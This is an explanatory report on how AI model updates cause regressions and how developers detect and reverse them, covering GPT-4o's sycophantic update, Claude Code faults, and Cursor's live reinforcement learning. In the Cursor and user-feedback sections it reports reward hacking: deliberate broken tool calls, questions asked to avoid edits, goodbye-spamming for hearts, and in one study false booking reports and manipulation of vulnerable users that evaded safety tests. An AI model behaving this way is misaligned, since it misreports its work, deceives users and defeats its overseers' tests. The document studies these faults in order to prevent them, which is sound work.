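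A developer could therefore approve an update after testing it with reasoning on, then expose users to the fault months later by lowering the default reasoning effort, without changing the weights again. Kaplan did not observe this in a commercial service. The experiments used two small open models, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately. Still, they are a good reason to test each update at every reasoning setting available to users.

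Kaplan also checked the method by comparing each model with itself. Across 40 configurations, the resource questions produced two false alarms, matching the expected rate of 5%. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could detect a drift of about 3 points when the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, the answers varied more and the smallest detectable drift rose to between 6.5 and 11 points. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could miss a substantial rise in compliance with dangerous requests.

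### Training a new version to keep old answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Early methods either ran several models together, which takes more computing power for every request, or used distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's predictions. Most of this work concerned classification, where a model picks from a fixed list of labels.

Echterhoff and colleagues, most of them at Apple, extended distillation to models that write text. Their method, MUSCLE, applies when a company has adapted a general model to one task, such as summarizing conversations, by training a small set of added weights called an adapter. When the general model changes, the company normally trains a new adapter, and the updated model gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. MUSCLE trains the new adapter further on the same task. This training keeps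 the adapted model's predictions close to the new version's when it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and pulls them toward the old version's when it doesn't.

| Update and task | Negative flips before | Negative flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 1 to 2, school math | 8.5% | 7.6% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
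| Phi 1.5 to 2, sentence completion | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school math | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

"Before" means the ordinary update and "after" means the update with MUSCLE. The first row shows the best result, a 40% reduction in negative flips. The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate, as they often are with frequent small updates, and helped much less when the new version was far more accurate. In the last row, the old model had solved only 3.4% of the problems, so imitating it made the new model less accurate.

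Part of the benefit in the first row probably comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to get questions wrong that the old version got right. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both versions.

MUSCLE requires an extra round of training for each task and a working copy of the old model, but only during that training. It does not handle updates that change how the model divides text into pieces. The old version may also pass on its biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues did not study. This would matter most when an update is meant to remove a fault. For example, if a developer wants to make a chatbot less flattering, training it to stay close to the old version could preserve the flattery. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, each adapted to one task, so they don't show how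 well the method would work for a general chatbot.

Newer approaches have had mixed results. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the margin by which a model scores the right label above the others, so that a small shift is less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It addresses image classification, not chatbots. Another approach merges the weights of two models, but Harmon (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging did not reliably keep a model from failing questions it had previously answered correctly.

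Sheng and Lu tried to predict which requests the new version would get wrong and send those to the old version. They studied six updates of open models on six benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence was the best predictor of errors. On harder math and code, comparing the probability each version gave to the answer helped more often.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three examples they highlight produced a clear gain. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old version repaired five of 17 negative flips but got two problems wrong that the new version had answered correctly, for a net gain of three. In the other two examples, lost answers offset more of the repairs. Sheng and Lu chose the best signals after seeing the results, so a real service might do worse. The developer must also keep both versions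 running.

Two studies from late 2026 apply the idea of a negative flip to other kinds of change. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the effects of replacing the retriever, the program that finds documents for a model to read. The new retriever may be better on average but miss a document that the old one found. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) examines models that learn to decline unanswerable questions and may then also decline ones they used to answer correctly. Its method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto, which the researchers set by measuring how many correct answers it would block.

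### What the old version contributes

Saved answers from an old version allow only a basic comparison. If testers kept one answer per prompt, they can't tell a negative flip from ordinary variation. When users report a new kind of fault, testers can't find out whether the old version had it too unless they happened to save its answer to a suitable prompt. They also can't test the old version at another reasoning setting, as Kaplan did.

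A working old version solves these problems and also serves as a control for the test itself. Kaplan ran the unmodified model again in every session and found that its scores varied by up to 3 points from one server to another. A tester who runs only the new version could mistake such a difference for an effect of the update. Running both versions through the same serving software on the same day reduces that risk. Many biases in an automated grader also cancel out if it grades both versions the same way.

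Training methods also need the old version, which MUSCLE uses as a teacher and Sheng and Lu use as a fallback. Outside researchers need access to it too. Chen and colleagues could compare GPT-4's March and June versions, and Narayanan and Kapoor could check the results within weeks, because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. Once gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down, outsiders will be able to compare newer models only with the answers they have saved from it.

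## How faulty updates got past developers' own checks

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a regression only if the comparison includes prompts and measures that expose it. In April 2025, OpenAI compared a new version of GPT-4o with the old one in several ways, liked most of the results, and released it, but had to withdraw it within days. Anthropic had similar problems with Claude in 2025 and again in 2026. Both companies published detailed postmortems.

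### A GPT-4o update that users preferred

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company developed the April update to GPT-4o. Engineers trained many versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions and the company compares the results. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

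HH combined several changes to training, which OpenAI says included better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes related to memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations). Each had looked beneficial when staff assessed it separately.

Experienced staff also chatted with the model before launch, but accounts differ on what they found. According to OpenAI, some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, which would mean that the testers recognized the fault but the process for passing on their warning failed.

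OpenAI gave more weight to the update's good quantitative results than to the testers' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. They edited the system prompt that night and started the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it had reverted the update.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. The same weights produced both those gains and the flattery, so the company couldn't remove the flattery and keep the gains without more training. Rolling back can therefore leave users with a milder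 form of the same fault.

### How user ratings can favor flattery

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training combines all reward signals into one score, so each signal's weight matters.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal, which measures quality, gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The signal based on user ratings gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total, the scores are:

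candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Once w exceeds one-third, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model toward flattery. As w rises toward that point, training still favors candor, but less and less strongly. If three changes to the recipe each raise the effective value of w by 12 percentage points, starting from zero, any two bring it to 24%, which is safe, but all three bring it to 36%. A team that tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would approve all three.

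These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it because OpenAI did not publish the weights. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a person feels just after reading an answer, so it can't show whether a business they asked about later failed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models learning to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving their answers.

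### Why no test blocked the launch

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

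The A/B test measured users' reactions through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users liked it.

The staff's own conversations with the model were the check that depended least on users' approval. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over those conversations. OpenAI agreed that this was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an early trial with volunteers for some updates.

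### OpenAI's promise to announce updates

OpenAI partly disclosed the April update in a release note dated April 25, which listed memory, better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive. A week later the company admitted that the note gave too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

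Earlier notes had been even less informative. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses of a new GPT-4o version differed but was still researching how to do so. In its note on GPT-4o mini that November, the company stated only which users had received an update.

OpenAI has mostly kept the first half of the promise when it changed a model on purpose. Ten days after making the promise, the company published a note about a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images. Between January and May 2026, its Model Release Notes covered five changes to the Instant models, including one that only edited the system prompt.

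The gaps in OpenAI's disclosures mostly concern settings and routing. OpenAI was late to publish a note on the cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time. It could not have announced the accidental part of that cut before discovering it, but the rest was deliberate. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed its routing of conversations that showed acute distress. Later that month, after users reacted strongly, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing such routing for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category. The Decoder reported that users could see the switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was active. OpenAI also published a note when it withdrew the faulty o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, but the same notes have no entry for that snapshot's release.

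OpenAI has done worse at disclosing limitations. In June 2025, it warned that a voice update could cause odd variations in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements, but none of the five notes on Instant models in early 2026 lists a known limitation. For example, the note on GPT-5.3 Instant's release doesn't mention the model's tendency to end replies with teasers such as "You'll never believe", which OpenAI reduced 13 days later, on March 16. OpenAI may not have noticed the tendency by the time of the release.

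Outsiders also have no list of OpenAI's actual updates to compare with the notes, so they can find a broken promise only when an unannounced change is noticed in some other way.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become less capable. It eventually traced them to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

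On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes spent so long reasoning that the program appeared frozen. Medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog inside the product, and they could switch back. Most kept the medium default, even after the company added notices and made the setting easier to find. After 34 days, on April 7, it restored the old default.

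On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

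Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. These checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

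Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code contained a bug, and it doesn't report how often the tool wrongly flags sound code.

The third change was the length limit described earlier, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of tests to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

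A test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss a drop of this size, and Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts its test used. Anthropic also ran several tests and highlighted one, which raises the risk that the result was due to chance, though that is less likely because the drop appeared in two models.

The dates can be put on a single timeline. Each period runs through the last full day before the next change.

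| Period in 2026 | Days | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to March 25 | 22 | Active | | |
| March 26 to April 6 | 12 | Active | Active | |
| April 7 to April 9 | 3 | | Active | |
| April 10 to April 15 | 6 | | | |
| April 16 to April 19 | 4 | | | Active |

Only two of the three faults were ever active at the same time, for 12 days. During those days, a user who turned the effort back up would still have had a forgetful assistant after a long break, and might have concluded that effort was not the problem. Some users may have had fewer than the six days without a fault, because the fix for the reasoning bug came in a new version of the program, which they may have installed late. The length limit was introduced on the same day as Opus 4.7, so nobody using that model in Claude Code had an earlier period without the limit for comparison.

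InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* cites an analysis from outside the company, in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without first studying it. Anthropic did not confirm all her findings, but they fit the causes it identified. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who, after April 20, found instructions in the prompt telling Claude to be brief. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from the word limits Anthropic had removed, so the company could have left other instructions with a similar effect in place.

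Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a change stays in limited use while staff look for faults. Anthropic also said more of its employees would use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### Faults in Claude's serving software in 2025

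The previous summer, the software that runs Anthropic's models had three overlapping faults, which the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes in order.

On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that could read much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change to how work was spread among servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too, so some people received many poor answers while others received none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on September 18.

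On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic undid the change on September 2. According to Willison (2025), the company had earlier reported serving bugs that affected two of its Opus models for 56.5 hours.

The remaining fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024, when they found that the software sometimes discarded the most likely next word. In late August 2025, they rewrote this part of the code and took the workaround out because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and that bug began to affect answers. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools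 could change the result. Anthropic restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

Anthropic had used safeguards that software teams recommend. It says it ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers check samples, and released changes to a small canary group first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Their results were also noisy, and the routing fault at first affected very few requests. If misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points. Even at the fault's peak, the score would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

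User reports were confusing because the faults had different symptoms and affected different models. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the routine server change, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could catch routing errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. His criticism was fair, because checking that the software never discards the most likely word would take much less work than trying to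 detect the effect in the quality of finished answers. However, this bug appeared only under certain server conditions, which the check would have had to reproduce.

Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. In a September 9 notice titled *Model output quality* (2025), it described two as resolved and said it was still looking for others. Three days later it added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3.

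### Two investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and repeated summaries of long conversations made the model less accurate. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of words made it switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

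The team had trouble narrowing down the causes because so many settings could vary. It removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent on-off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test. The team also moved every OpenAI employee to the setup that customers used. Anthropic partly adopted the same remedy six months later.

An outside developer, johnzfitch, later found a fault that the investigation had missed. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch's account, traced it to a security measure that ran each time the program started. OpenAI had first shipped the measure on October 1, 2025. johnzfitch reported the fault on January 8, 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it. By then the measure had been in use for 99 days, 69 of them after OpenAI published its findings.

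A different problem developed over several model versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff noticed the increase but did not find it alarming. It grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time they saw that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

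A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style led the model to mention goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and some of the model's own answers became training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. For Codex, the company had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

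A habit of mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but a more serious habit could spread in the same way. Comparing neighboring versions would have shown only part of the goblin habit's growth, and rolling back to the previous version would have returned users to a model that already had it.

### Comparing detection and reversal

Times in the table start from the first release of the change. "Detection" means the company recognized a fault. The table shows an upper limit where the company gave no exact date.

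| Case | Layer changed | Disclosure at the time | First warning | Detection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Weights | Brief note, without the flattery | Staff, before launch | 3 days | 5 days |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Default setting | Yes, in the product | Users | Complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Harness | None mentioned | Users | Under 15 days | 15 days |
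| Claude Code, length limit | System prompt | None mentioned | Users | At most 4 days | 4 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Serving software | None mentioned | Users | At most 30 days | 30 days |
| Claude, stray characters | Serving software | None mentioned | Probably users | At most 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude, discarded words | Serving software | None mentioned | Unclear for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | At most 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
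| Goblins | Weights | None mentioned | Users and a researcher | Cause found after about four months | No clean version to restore |

The change to the default effort was the easiest to undo but took one of the longest times to reverse, because Anthropic knew what it had changed and initially thought the trade-off was worthwhile. More sensitive monitoring would not have settled whether it was. The four days it took to reverse the length limit are a poor guide to how quickly developers notice bad prompt edits, because Anthropic was already investigating six weeks of complaints when it added the limit. Otherwise, it might have taken much longer to examine the prompt.

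In most of these cases, user complaints alerted the company before its own tests did. Automated monitoring can catch a fault faster when the fault changes something it measures, such as the content flags that exposed the faulty o4-mini snapshot. Neither company had an equally simple way to count flattery or forgetfulness.

These cases are a selected sample from two companies, which wrote the accounts themselves, usually after public complaints. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it doesn't normally publish so much technical detail. A fault that nobody notices never gets a postmortem, so typical detection times are probably longer than those in the table. Companies also have reasons to describe their motives favorably. Anthropic said it deleted old reasoning to improve speed and lower costs for users, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company mainly wanted to save itself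 money. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Small, separate changes made several repairs easier. Anthropic could delete one instruction and keep Opus 4.7, and it could correct the reasoning bug without retraining. OpenAI had combined its April changes in one set of weights, so it had to withdraw the improvements along with the flattery. It also had to work out afterwards which changes had contributed to the flattery.

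The advantage shrank when several small changes were active at once. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, different users encountered different faults at the same time, and their reports looked like random variation. Internal experiments added to the differences between what staff and customers were running. A soak period for each change would help only if the teams for prompts, the harness and the serving software coordinated their schedules. Otherwise one team could release a change during another's soak period, and neither would know which change had caused a new complaint.

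## Models retrained from user feedback every few hours

A soak period works only if a change stays in place for days. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, can replace the weights of its programming model, Composer, several times a day. It retrains the model on users' reactions through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer trains a model with rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain the method and describe two faults it produced in Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 26, 2026).

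### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor serves a checkpoint to customers, and software in the editor records how they respond. The company gathers billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and converts the responses into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the weights. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of its own engineers. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and repeats the process. Each round takes about five hours.

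Developers mostly train coding models in simulation rather than on real user sessions. They can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate. Models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, as Federico Cassano remarks in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

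The cycle is short because each round of feedback is useful only for a small step. Cursor's earlier system, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, shows why. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

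0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes Tab to make a suggestion when p is above 25% and to show nothing otherwise. Each update relies on an estimate of which small change to the weights would raise the average reward, and that estimate is valid only for the model that produced the suggestions. If Tab makes too many suggestions on Monday, training on Monday's rejections correctly pushes it to make fewer. But if Cursor trained on Monday's data all week, those rejections would keep pushing after the problem was fixed, and Tab would end up making too few. Cursor tries to train fully or almost fully on data from the current model, which is called on-policy data.

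For Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours and could draw on more than 400 million requests a day. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If users worked in the editor as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

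Slower testing would leave this data usable, because customers would keep using the old checkpoint and giving feedback on it. But a developer that tested each checkpoint for three weeks could make only 17 of these small updates a year, which would remove most of the method's value.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 among customers using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. With the retrained version, Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't say how many checkpoints separated the versions.

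The number of checkpoints matters because a single update's effect is probably too small for an A/B test to detect. If 10% of sessions normally include a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% relative reduction is 0.313 percentage points. By the formula for unpaired tests, Cursor would need about 147,000 sessions per version to detect that reliably. If the improvement built up evenly over 20 checkpoints, detecting one checkpoint's share would take 400 times as many sessions, or nearly 59 million per version. An A/B test can therefore show that a week of updates helped without showing whether any particular update did harm.

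All three measures also concern the customer's immediate experience. An edit may persist because it is correct or because nobody has read it closely. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole may discover it a year later, if at all, and by then the reward has already shaped the model's weights. The figures don't cover how Composer responds to a request for malicious software. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes additional tests of ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but none of them measures refusal of harmful requests.

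### Two faults in Composer's rewards

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful task earns 1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.4 on average:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call earned Composer zero reward, which was better than the penalty for a failed attempt, so training taught it to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had created this zero by accident, through a rule about which data to keep. Cursor corrected the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If the penalty for a broken call is as large as the penalty for failure, an honest attempt can never score worse. Tab's reward includes a similar zero on purpose, because showing nothing is the right choice when a suggestion would probably be wrong.

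The other fault was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually discouraged further questions. Without a change, the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. It has not published the new formula.

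This fault could have improved one of the A/B results, the share of edits that users keep. If Composer attempts 100 edits and users keep 80, the share is 80%. If it replaces the 20 riskiest edits with questions, and users would have kept only 8 of those, they keep 72 of the remaining 80, or 90%. The score rises even though the model has done less useful work. A developer that tracks this share should therefore also track how many edits the model makes.

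### Whether users expose such faults

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developer wanted, but they argue that it also makes the hacking easier to notice. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and react badly when the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report".

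Cursor's own cases only partly support this argument. Staff found the excessive questions by watching the edit rate, which is separate from the reward, while the reward was encouraging the behavior. Cursor doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls. The argument also holds only if the reward reflects what users want, and both faults arose because it didn't.

In a larger experiment at Meta, users rewarded a hack. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, as about 0.1% of replies do. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and tested them with real users, who sent each version at least a million prompts.

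| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The more heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn while the user kept writing. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the more lightly trained version and 16% in the other.

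Heart counts did not reveal these problems, since users gave the most hearts to the version with the worst habit, repeatedly saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations. They also found that the reward model gave lower scores to valid refusals, because people rarely reward refusals, and that filtering the data barely helped. They used a separate safety reward to counteract this, but still measured some loss of safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted and actual heart rates correlated at 0.95, so the predictions could help decide which versions to release. But they would have favored the version that kept saying goodbye, and Han and colleagues warn against using them without other checks.

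The harm can be much worse when users want something dangerous. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to report that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. In another, the model acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users who wanted it to approve of drug use or violence. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

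Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable. The model learned to recognize them from their backgrounds and encouraged harmful behavior in them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, so the model looked safer than it was. The simulated users were cruder than real people, and their backgrounds contained clear hints of who was gullible. Still, even a small group of vulnerable users would create the same incentive in a live service with millions of users, as the ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggest.

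Cursor's argument is therefore strongest where users care whether an answer worked and soon find out, as when code doesn't run. The argument is weaker for hidden security holes, and weaker still for a companion chatbot, where the user may enjoy the harmful answer. Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result. Their feedback would show more clearly whether the work succeeded, but they would see less of how Composer did it.

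### Fifty small losses

Small losses of safety can add up unnoticed, like the small gains in hacking skill described earlier, if a developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model starts with a safety score of 95, and each update lowers it by 0.2 points. The developer's release rule, or gate, blocks an update only if it scores more than 0.5 points below the previous version. All 50 updates pass:

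50 × 0.2 = 10 points lost

The score is now 85. At one update every five hours, this takes 250 hours, a little over ten days.

If the developer compares each version with the original instead, the same 0.5-point allowance blocks the third update, which would bring the total loss to 0.6 points. An allowance of 2 points would let only ten updates through. A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to measure. If one update flips 5% of test results, detecting a 0.2-point fall takes about 98,000 prompts, according to the formula for paired tests. If 15% of results have flipped after fifty updates, detecting the 10-point fall takes only about 120.

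Statisticians call this problem bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last approved one and still count as "no worse". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were slightly better on one measure and worse by twice as much on another, alternating which measure improved. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

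| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline, from 78.7% | Rise, then repeated falls and recoveries, from 69.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limiting accumulated error | 78.1% | 79.9% |

The fixed baseline prevented most of the steady decline. It did badly in the other simulation because the first version was poor. Once the software had improved by ten points, later updates could lose much of that gain and still perform better than the original. The rule that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations, but it was slower to approve good updates when the software was improving quickly.

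For a safety score, a developer could get much of the same protection by comparing each update with both the first version and the best so far. But one lucky test result would make the best score too high, so the developer should confirm a new best score before adopting it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for limiting accumulated error can't do so indefinitely without holding back many good updates. One solution they suggest is for experts to carry out a full review every couple of years and rely on an automatic gate between reviews. A model that changes every five hours would go through about 3,500 updates in two years, so it would need reviews much more often.

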